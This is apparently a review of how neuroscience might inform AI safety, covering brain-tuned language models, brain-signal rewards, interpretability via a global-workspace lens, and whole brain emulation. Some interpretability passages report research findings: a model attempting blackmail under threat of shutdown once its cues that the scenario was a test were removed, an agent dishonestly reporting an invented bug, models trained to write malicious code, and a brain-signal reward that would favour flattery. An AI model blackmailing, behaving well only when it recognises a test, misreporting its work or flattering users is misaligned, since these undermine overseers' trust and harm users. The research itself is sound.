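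4. The speech model turns a stretch of sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) o₁, …, o_N. A new linear layer predicts the brain image from their average: ŷ = W · (o₁ + … + o_N)/N + b.
5. A training program compares the prediction with the recorded image y and calculates the loss L = Σᵥ (ŷᵥ − yᵥ)², where v runs over the voxels. It then adjusts W, b and the upper layers of the speech model to reduce L.

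A linear layer can only use information that the vectors already contain, so reducing the loss pushes the speech model to represent the features of the sound that drive the listener's brain activity. The team trained a separate model for each listener on 24 stories, used two more to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on one other.

Brain-tuning made wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT about 30% better at predicting activity in the brain's higher language areas, but it did not significantly improve Whisper's predictions. The tuned models of all three families also got better at tasks such as recognising words and identifying the action a spoken command called for. Emotion recognition was the exception, improving slightly in one family and declining slightly in the other two. The benefit depended on pairing the sounds with the right brain images, since the models generally performed worse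 when the team used images from the wrong moments.

Another comparison weakens the case for using brain data. Moussa and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 to reproduce the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model, for the same stories. This training worked slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks that brain-tuning had improved most. Running Llama 2 on a few hours of stories is far cheaper than scanning eight people, and Llama 2 was trained on text, a record of human behaviour.

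The two tasks were identifying the phonemes (speech sounds) in a clip and telling apart the three kinds of sentence in a standard set of speech recordings. Both seem to depend on sound at least as much as on meaning. Moussa and colleagues treat them as signs of semantic understanding largely because models that learned from Llama 2 also did well on them. The gains from brain-tuning shrank as the speech models grew, which suggests the method may help less with the far larger systems that companies now sell.

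More data may offset some of this. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, mapped different people's brains onto a common surface and trained one model on about 16 hours of recordings from each of three listeners. For people who were not in the training data, the tuned model needed about a fifth of the usual recordings to predict their brain activity as well as the original model did. With all the recordings, it improved the predictions by up to 50%. *BrainWavLM* (2025) also reports better predictions for a person left out of training. On two speech tasks, however, Moussa and Toneva's model only matched the version that had learned from Llama 2.

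### Language models that read

Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested brain-tuning on three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters) in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. One dataset came from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in about 40 minutes. Each word appeared for half a second, so every brain image covered four words. That is too coarse to show the separate steps of a quick thought, which limits how much of a thought process a model can learn from fMRI data.

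Training used a combined loss:

L = 0.1 · L_language + 10 · L_brain

L_language measures how badly the model predicts words, and L_brain measures how badly it predicts the scans. Some models learned to reduce both. For others, the program reversed the training signal from L_brain, so these "misaligned" models learned to suppress information about brain activity while still predicting words well. The control models had the same reversed training, but with the scans shuffled.

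On more than 200 language tests, the misaligned models did worse overall than the controls, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker and partly inconsistent. The models tuned towards the brain beat the controls in every setting, but they did not always beat the original models, so the control training may have done some damage. The tuned models also differed from the controls in two ways: they received the correct scans and avoided the reversed training.

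The tests covered grammar, meaning and reasoning, but none measured whether a model was honest or avoided harm. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models may be safer, but cite only the roadmap in support. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* also examined skill, using recordings from bilingual readers to test whether the benefits carry over to several languages.

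### A null result on moral judgement

One experiment addressed moral judgment, a subject close to safety. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used scans from a 2013 study in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each one from 1 to 4. The team trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions and to answer questions from ETHICS, a test of moral common sense. They ran the training 450 times with different settings.

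The table gives the average accuracy on ETHICS and the brain score, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity. The team did not list brain scores for BERT-base.

| Model | Accuracy after training on ETHICS only | Accuracy after training on ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
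| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Adding brain data brought no consistent gain in accuracy and no significant gain in brain score. The small differences mean little because results varied widely between runs. For RoBERTa with brain data, the team's expected range over four runs was 53% to 91%. The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in the visual regions used as a control.

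Mineault and colleagues suspect that the team had too little data, which is plausible because even the speech models needed hours of recordings from each person. The result therefore doesn't show that the idea is wrong, but it leaves the safety case without a positive example. In their roadmap, they write that they have yet to see brain data improve a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety. The later brain-tuning studies described above didn't test for such an improvement.

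### Using the brain's approval as a reward

Other researchers would record the people who judge a model's answers. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which a person reads an answer while a device records brain areas involved in judging value. A simple version of the reward might be

R = r + λv − μa

where r is the person's deliberate rating, v is the value signal from the brain, a is a sign of negative emotion, and λ and μ set how much the brain signals count. Eye tracking could link each signal to the part of the answer the person was reading at that moment.

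*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate whether a user was satisfied with a language model's answer. The model then revised its answer based on that estimate. The revised answers were significantly closer to what users preferred, although the signal only distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied. The method might be most useful to people who find it hard to type or speak.

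Rewarding satisfaction could backfire as a safety method. Suppose the weights λ and μ are both 0.5. An honest but unwelcome answer gets a rating of 0.6, a value signal of 0.2 and a negative signal of 0.4, so its reward is 0.5. A flattering answer gets a rating of only 0.5, but its value signal is 0.8 and its negative signal is 0, so its reward is 0.9. The person rated the honest answer higher, but adding the brain signals would train the model to flatter. Language models already tend to tell people what they want to hear, and rewarding a more direct measure of pleasure could make that worse.

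### What brain data add to behaviour

Behaviour is much cheaper to collect than brain activity, and it can also reveal something about how people think. In one common method, people look at three pictures and say which two are most alike. If someone says that picture a is more like b than like c, a training program can use the loss

L = max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + m)

where d is the distance between two pictures in the model's internal representation and m is a safety margin. The loss falls to zero once a is closer to b than to c by at least m. Mineault and colleagues describe a study that first trained a teacher model on such judgements and then used it to label a large set of images. Vision models that learned from those labels became more robust and needed fewer examples to learn new categories.

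In another experiment, people clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise it, and a vision model learned to focus on the same parts. The model became harder to fool with adversarial examples and better matched neurons in the monkey visual cortex, even though its training used no brain recordings. These are some of the benefits that researchers had sought from animal neural data.

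Mineault and colleagues accept that researchers should show that brain data has an advantage over behavioural data before they pay for large brain datasets. They see two possible advantages. Brain data might contain information that behaviour can't reveal, or it might supply more information for the same money.

Hidden motives are the most obvious example of something brain data might reveal that behaviour can't. But to train a detector for deceit, researchers need examples in which they already know who is lying. They usually get these by telling volunteers to lie, and the brain activity of someone who lies on instruction may differ from that of someone who lies for gain. A detector could therefore work well in the laboratory but fail in the cases that matter most, and researchers couldn't use behaviour to discover the mistake.

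### The benchmark of 10 bits per second

Mineault and colleagues compare amounts of information in bits per second. They cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages and that most other behaviour carries no more than about 10. They take 10 bits per second as the rate brain recordings need to reach. They also collected reported rates from brain-computer interfaces, and the table shows a selection.

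| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG with flickering lights | Spelling | 16.9 |
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding speech | 13.3 |
| Implanted electrodes | Moving a cursor | 8.0 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 7.0 |
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding handwriting | 6.6 |
| EEG without flickering lights | Spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow | Decoding intended movements | 0.09 |
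| Near-infrared light shone through the scalp | Choosing among three options | 0.08 |

These rates are hard to compare, partly because of how researchers calculate them. If a person chooses among N options and the computer identifies the choice correctly with probability P, a standard formula for the number of bits per choice is

log₂N + P · log₂P + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

With 40 options and 90% accuracy, each choice carries about 4.3 bits, so two choices a second would give 8.6 bits per second. The formula assumes that every option is equally likely. In real text some letters are far more common than others, so the formula overstates how much information a spelling device transmits. Text decoders often use a language model to fill in likely words, which makes it hard to say how much of the text came from the brain.

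The tasks differ even more than the calculations. In the fastest EEG system, each letter flickers at its own rate, and the computer works out which one the person is looking at. An eye tracker could get much the same information, which doesn't show how the person thinks. Functional ultrasound may have more potential than its score suggests, because the experiment covered a very small volume of brain. Mineault and colleagues say a field of view thousands of times larger is possible in theory.

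The larger problem is that most of these systems decode messages that people are trying to send. Electrodes that decode speech at 13.3 bits per second recover about a third as much information as talking would convey. For process supervision, researchers want what the person would not or could not say, and the scores in the table don't measure that. A method with a low score that captured some of this information might be more useful than one with a high score that captured only what the person could have typed.

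The benchmark may also be too strict. A rater who spends 30 seconds reading two answers and then picks one supplies at most one bit, or about 0.03 bits per second. Even a weak brain signal could add to that. But the rater could explain the choice aloud, which would add far more without a scanner.

Brain data compares less favorably when cost is included. If a rater costs $20 an hour and supplies 10 bits per second, while an fMRI session costs $500 an hour and supplies 7, the rater provides about 36 times as many bits per dollar. Mineault and colleagues rule out fMRI for large projects for this reason, but still recommend it for first tests. For later projects, they suggest implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface and functional ultrasound. Nobody would undergo surgery to have electrodes placed just to label data, so these recordings would have to come from patients who need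 the electrodes anyway.

### A model built from behaviour alone

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) shows how much researchers can achieve with behavioural data. The team collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. To save computing power, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

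Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than established psychological models did. It also generalized to experiments with a new story or a changed structure. After training only on people's choices, its internal activity matched human brain activity more closely than before. This weakens the case for an expensive brain dataset, since the training had already produced some of the similarity that brain data would be used to create.

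Critics dispute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating a match in behaviour as evidence that the model and people share mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses the limits of prediction as a form of explanation in cognitive science. For example, someone who plays two slot machines may keep choosing the left one because it has paid more. A model could predict those choices just as well from the rule "people usually repeat their last choice", without representing the payouts at all. The two explanations predict different choices only when the payouts change.

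This is the same kind of shortcut that process supervision is supposed to prevent, so the critics' objection supports collecting some data on how people reach their choices. Those data need not come from the brain, because response times, eye movements and people's spoken accounts of their reasoning would also help distinguish the two explanations, and laboratories can collect them cheaply.

A model that accurately predicts human choices is not automatically safe. The Centaur model learned to reproduce people's errors and biases along with their good decisions. It could help developers predict how users will react to an AI system, but a system that acted as Centaur predicts would be only as careful as the experiment participants whose choices Centaur learned from.

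### Puzzles as a source of human data

The roadmap also recommends recording people's behaviour and brain activity as they solve puzzles like those in ARC, a series of tests that require the solver to work out an unstated rule. Its description of these as tasks "where humans greatly outperform conventional AI systems" was reasonable in 2024, but AI systems have since caught up on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on them.

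A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI.

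A large brain-recording project takes years. If researchers choose puzzles that people solve better than AI systems do, the AI systems could catch up before the data are ready. High puzzle scores are also weak evidence of safety. Mineault and colleagues also suggest recording people as they play games that involve cooperation, bargaining and deception, such as Diplomacy and poker. This suggestion has held up better because winning such a game doesn't show that a player treated others fairly, so data on how people make decisions in these games could remain useful even after AI systems outplay them.

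### Privacy

The recordings that would be most useful for safety are also the most private. Mineault and colleagues want at least ten hours of data from each person, ideally hundreds, and suggest recording moral and social decisions. They also want datasets that other researchers can easily find and reuse. A participant would therefore give strangers a detailed record of how their brain responds to temptation, unfairness or people they distrust. Removing the participant's name might not make the data anonymous, because differences between brains could identify them.

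Until recently, volunteers had some protection because a decoder worked only for people who had spent many hours in the scanner. Newer methods transfer between people. Moussa and Toneva's model predicts brain activity from speech rather than reading thoughts, but a decoder can use such a model to find which of many possible sentences best fits a recording. If the model needs only a fifth as much data from each new person, volunteers have less protection.

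Consent is also difficult, because nobody can foresee every use of a recording. Karpov and colleagues trained language models on scans of volunteers who had agreed in writing, years earlier, to take part in a study published in 2013. A volunteer who later withdraws can ask a laboratory to delete the recording, but its influence is hard to remove from a model that others have already downloaded. Paid raters would face a further risk, because an employer that records their brains for training data might also learn when they are tired or bored.

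Stricter rules on access would reduce these risks but make it harder to pool recordings, and pooling improved brain-tuning between 2024 and 2025. Both speech studies used the same public dataset of eight listeners, who heard stories written for a general audience. Far fewer people are likely to volunteer if the recordings concern their own moral choices.

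## Neuroscience methods for understanding artificial networks

Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what large networks of cells compute, and some of their methods also work on artificial networks. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models in this way call their field mechanistic interpretability. Mineault and colleagues see two uses for it in AI safety. Auditors could look inside a model for faults that ordinary tests miss, such as whether a false answer comes from ignorance or deception. Engineers could then correct a fault by altering the part of the network that causes it.

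### Methods that carry over

To measure a neuron's tuning, experimenters vary one property of a stimulus and record how the response changes. AI researchers did the same with units in an image-recognition network that seemed to detect curves. They first adjusted images step by step to make each unit respond as strongly as possible, and checked which photographs excited it most. They then showed the units curves of different angles and tightness. The units preferred similar curvature, but different units preferred different angles, much as some neurons in the visual cortex do. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main findings.

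Tuning shows what a unit responds to but not what it does, so neuroscientists also silence or stimulate neurons. The equivalents in an artificial network are ablation, which removes activity, and steering, which adds it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used both on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they added the activity pattern for a concept such as lightning and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, it named the concept in up to 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they silenced a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to later ones. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

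Other methods treat the activity of a whole population as a point in space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences in which one word was a blend of two country names, A and B. For each layer, they calculated how far the activity h lay along the line between the activity for pure B and pure A:

p = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

A p of 0 means pure B and a p of 1 means pure A. In early layers, p rose smoothly as the share of A in the blend increased. From a little over a third of the way through the network, p stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, so the model represented one country rather than a blend.

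Similarity analysis compares two networks, or two layers, whose units don't correspond. As in the simulation with a robust teacher network, researchers compare two tables of how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs. If both networks respond alike to a cat and a dog but differently to a car, they may represent the three in the same way even though no two units match. One measure, centred kernel alignment, is

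CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where K and L are the two tables after centring, which removes the average activity. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to a scaling factor. Gurnee and colleagues applied this to the directions of activity that make the model more likely to say each word. The layers fell into three groups: roughly the first third, a long middle section and the last few.

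### Single units or whole populations

Mineault and colleagues contrast two traditions in neuroscience. Researchers in the Sherringtonian tradition, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explain a brain by what individual neurons respond to and how they connect. Those in the Hopfieldian tradition, named after the physicist John Hopfield, look for the explanation in patterns of activity across many neurons.

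The curve detectors fit the Sherringtonian view, but most units in language models respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share of units with a single clear meaning range from 0% to 35%. Deleting the units involved in an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour because other units can also produce it.

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction. Suppose two units represent Paris as (1, 0), tennis as (0, 1) and whales as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both Paris and whales, so it can't be interpreted on its own. Activity of (0.7, 0.7) could also mean whales, or a mixture of Paris and tennis at 0.7 strength each.

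A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activity, resolves such cases by preferring explanations that use few concepts:

a = max(0, W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂a

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here h is the original activity, a lists how strongly each feature is present, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first part of the loss penalises errors, and the second penalises using many features. In the example, whales alone gives a total of 1, while the mixture gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the autoencoder uses whales. The method works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

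Like a neuron, each feature has its own tuning, but it is a direction across many units, so the method draws on both traditions. Researchers often let another language model name the features, but a plausible name may be wrong. To check whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers can steer the model by replacing its activation vector h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, for example, kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the subject. Engineers might use the same method to suppress flattery or dangerous instructions.

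### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody fully knows how a brain works, so neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

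| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Several "types" of transistor with similar connections | The chip has only one physical type |
| Lesions | Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 had no effect; some others stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
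| Average activity of regions | Rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity | The registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, it missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduction to six shared patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes instructions |

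Many of the individual findings were correct, but together they did not reveal what engineering students learn, that a processor repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. The lesion results show how such an analysis can mislead. If only Donkey Kong needed a particular addition circuit while starting up, removing a transistor from that circuit would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor just helps to add numbers.

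One objection is that brains differ from chips. For instance, brains may be more strongly divided into specialised areas, which would make tuning more informative. Jonas and Kording accept the need for caution in generalising, but point out that the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain because it is small and free of noise.

Their experiments were also fairly crude. The simulation only started the games, and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording write that lesions would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They did not write special programs to do this, because neuroscientists cannot isolate one computation in an animal so cleanly. AI researchers can design inputs and interventions much more freely, so the test is mainly a warning against collecting data and hoping that standard analyses will explain it. That warning also applies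 to AI models, since complete access to the chip was not enough to explain how it worked.

Jonas and Kording discuss a stricter standard, under which researchers understand a part of a system if they can replace it with one they built themselves. The hand-built curve circuit came close to meeting that standard, but it covered only a small part of one network.

### Looking for a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed a theory as well as methods from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and unconscious, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read from. People can then talk about this information and reason with it. The team asked whether language models had developed something with a similar role.

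They began with information that a model is ready to put into words, and found it with a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

1. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. The final version determines which token the model is likely to produce next.
2. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the final list at the same position and at all later ones.
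3. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. Averaging keeps a pattern's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes effects peculiar to one text.
4. They multiply the current h by J and apply the model's usual output step. The result is a ranking of the words that the activity disposes the model to say.

In symbols, J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t, where t and t′ are positions in the text.

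When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The team then measured how much of h lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same method redirected the answers to 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

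These word directions seem to matter more than their size suggests. In a larger set of 90 questions, they accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in the model's representation of the unspoken concept. Swapping this part changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the team swapped the remainder while also holding the concept's word directions fixed, the answer changed in only 6% of cases.

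As the theory predicts, many automatic tasks did not depend on the workspace. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or sentiment judgements.

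The evidence that one representation serves many purposes is weaker. The team swapped concepts such as France and China in 16 kinds of question, including ones about capitals and languages. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not find the directions it uses for them.

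### What the workspace reveals about safety

The team also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model answered, and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing and fiction, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. A model's good behaviour in a safety test can therefore depend partly on recognising the test.

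In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to explain its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. On a second test of honesty, removing them reversed only part of the gain.

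These results make the lens a promising tool for auditors, but it can miss a dangerous plan. It only identifies concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so it might give the same list for a plan to deceive a user and a plan to warn the user about deception. Gurnee and colleagues add that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the workspace. They do not claim that monitoring the workspace is enough to make a model safe.

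The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's main developers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues describe many parallels, but note that loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors doubt that the evidence establishes a full global workspace. The theory traditionally describes a workspace that coordinates separate specialised modules, and nobody has shown that language models have such modules.

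Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experiences. They studied their own company's models, so independent checks matter. The commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes a replication of some findings on a model with publicly available weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Applying interpretability tools to brains

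Mineault and colleagues think that neuroscientists could benefit from tools developed for AI, and that few have tried them. A digital twin is the easiest place to start because it is itself an artificial network. Researchers could run a twin on two images, copy the activity of one layer from the first run into the second, and see which neurons' predicted responses change. This technique, called activation patching, would show which stage of the twin matters for each neuron.

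Experimenters would then have to check the result in an animal, as they already do in inception loops. There, they use a twin to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, then show it to the animal and record the response. A successful test confirms the prediction, but the brain may produce the response through a different mechanism from the twin's.

Applying the tools directly to neural recordings is harder. A sparse autoencoder can only find patterns among the recorded neurons, and some of the features it finds may be noise. Researchers also can't yet use light or electrodes to impose a chosen pattern on a whole population of neurons, as they can with steering in a language model.

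However, AI research can suggest what to look for in the brain. The word directions in Claude overlap, so the same units also carry information outside the workspace, whereas the original theory predicted specialised neurons with long fibres. Dehaene and Naccache want to use large recordings from the prefrontal cortex to find out whether the brain also uses overlapping patterns. They still think dedicated cells are likely, because a brain faces physical constraints that a computer does not.

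### How much neuroscience still adds

AI researchers can read and change every unit and weight in a network, and run the same input through it as often as they like. Many neuroscience methods exist to work without these advantages. For example, experimenters average a neuron's responses over repeated trials to reduce noise that an artificial network doesn't have. The random error in an average of n responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

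Neuroscientists also have powerful methods for analysing activity that circulates through loops, but these don't suit the transformers behind most language models, which have no loops within a single pass. Mineault and colleagues suggest trying these methods on state-space models, a type of AI network that updates an internal state over time, and borrowing more from connectomics. They also suggest building networks with separate modules or sparse connections, which might be easier to understand from the start. But they concede that AI interpretability may already have absorbed many of the insights neuroscience can offer.

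The workspace study supports that view in part. Its lens refines the logit lens, an earlier AI tool, and swapping concepts required more control than any neuroscientist has over a brain. Other AI researchers had already found unspoken intermediate concepts in language models and changed the models' answers by altering those concepts. Neuroscience mainly contributed a list of properties to test together, including whether the model could still perform automatic tasks without the workspace.

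It also supplied experimental designs. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test from psychology that pits deliberate control against an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about croissants and the Louvre, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country, but it made the model answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. Those layers therefore help the model hold back an obvious answer, which researchers would have missed if they had only asked it to name the country.

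Researchers could test separately whether such ideas improve safety by using models with known faults, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip with known workings. Gurnee and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two models trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" even on ordinary requests. A fairer test would hide the fault from the investigators and give some of them only standard AI tools and others the neuroscience-inspired tools as well. If the second group found no more faults than the first, neuroscience would have little left to add to this kind of auditing.

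## Emulating a human brain as a safer form of AI

The main attraction of whole brain emulation as a safety strategy is that researchers would not have to work out in advance which parts of the brain make people behave well. A faithful copy, built from a scan of one person's neurons and synapses, would be a general intelligence with that person's memories, habits and values.

### The case for emulation

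In 2014 Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think that emulation would be safer than other routes to general AI:

- People have long experience of predicting one another, so they could understand an emulation better than an unfamiliar kind of machine, and it could understand them.
- An emulation would probably start with human motives and values.
- Progress would be slow and easy to follow, because emulation requires huge investments in scanning and recording equipment. Other routes might speed up suddenly after a scientific insight.

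Drawing on a 2012 paper by Anders Sandberg, Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate why supporters want to copy the brain itself and not just a person's behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The same reasoning applies to values. A model trained on a person's writing may express kind opinions on familiar subjects but act quite differently in a new situation, whereas an accurate emulation should do what the person would have done.

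*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Daniel Eth's even stronger claim that emulation is likely the best path to safe general AI, especially if researchers copy particularly moral people.

### Would a copy stay human?

An emulated human brain could be unsafe even though human minds are familiar. Many people are cruel or biased, and an emulation could inherit aggression and a desire for power along with kindness. Copying someone known for being very moral would reduce this risk, but they earned that reputation while laws and other people limited what they could do. An emulation with many copies of itself might face much weaker limits.

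*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) suggests uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one emulation behaves badly. This would help if the fault lay in one person's character, but much less if it lay in the emulation method, because the whole team would then share it.

An emulation could also change after it starts running. *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that an emulation may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. An adult brain has learned to control a particular body in the physical world. Byrnes lists this as a possible difficulty, although he notes that people can adapt to paralysis or the removal of a gland.

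Small errors in the model may be more dangerous. According to a 2026 LessWrong analysis, antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect emotion or memory by changing the brain's chemistry. An emulation whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who had taken drugs for a long time, with a recognisable but altered personality. Because such changes build up slowly, a short test might miss them.

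Bostrom's third reason also has a weakness. Mineault and colleagues suggest that coarse simulations might help researchers build better ones, so progress could be faster than expected. Scanning the first brain would be slow and visible, but a second copy would then need only more computers.

Mineault and colleagues accept that each of Bostrom's reasons has flaws, but reply that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. If other forms of advanced AI had a 20% chance of causing a disaster and emulations had a 10% chance, emulations would still be dangerous, but they would be preferable. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so the reply shows only that imperfect humans could be an acceptable model.

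The roadmap's preferred solution, copying only selected traits such as cooperation, would leave out the worst human traits. But it would also weaken Bostrom's first reason, because nobody has experience of a human mind without aggression or ambition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* similarly notes that AI systems merely inspired by the brain may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. It also describes a compromise, in which an AI system starts from values that all mammals share and learns the details from human behaviour.

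### What is missing at human scale

According to Asimov Press, any viable emulation would need a wiring diagram, models of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No model of any animal has all four. Researchers don't even have the wiring diagram for humans, and mapping a brain that size would be extremely expensive with current methods.

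Researchers also can't record most of a human brain's neurons individually, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to continue for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. A larger synapse tends to be stronger, for example, and the types of the two cells it joins partly determine how quickly it acts. But these relationships vary a lot, and researchers have not yet established them for most types of brain cell.

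Learning is probably the hardest part to reproduce, because it depends on processes that run at very different speeds:

| Process | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its input | Milliseconds |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| A synapse changes for the long term | Minutes to hours |
| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks |

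According to the LessWrong analysis, scientists understand the brain's fast processes fairly well and its slow ones much less. Most brain models leave out the slow ones. A human emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a lasting memory.

The rules for the slow processes are hard to measure because the most detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after it changes. Laboratories could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and preserve them at different moments. The LessWrong analysis estimates that this would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would require.

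The order of the work also matters, because scanning a brain in this detail destroys it. If researchers later found that they should have recorded another molecule, they could not scan the same person again.

### How much computing an emulation would take

The models closest to real biology divide each neuron into many small segments and calculate the voltage in each one. Mineault and colleagues report that such models take about 500 core-hours to simulate one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 neurons. (A core-hour is one hour's work by one processor core.) If the cost grows in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of a human brain would take

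(86 billion / 50,000) × 500 = 860 million core-hours

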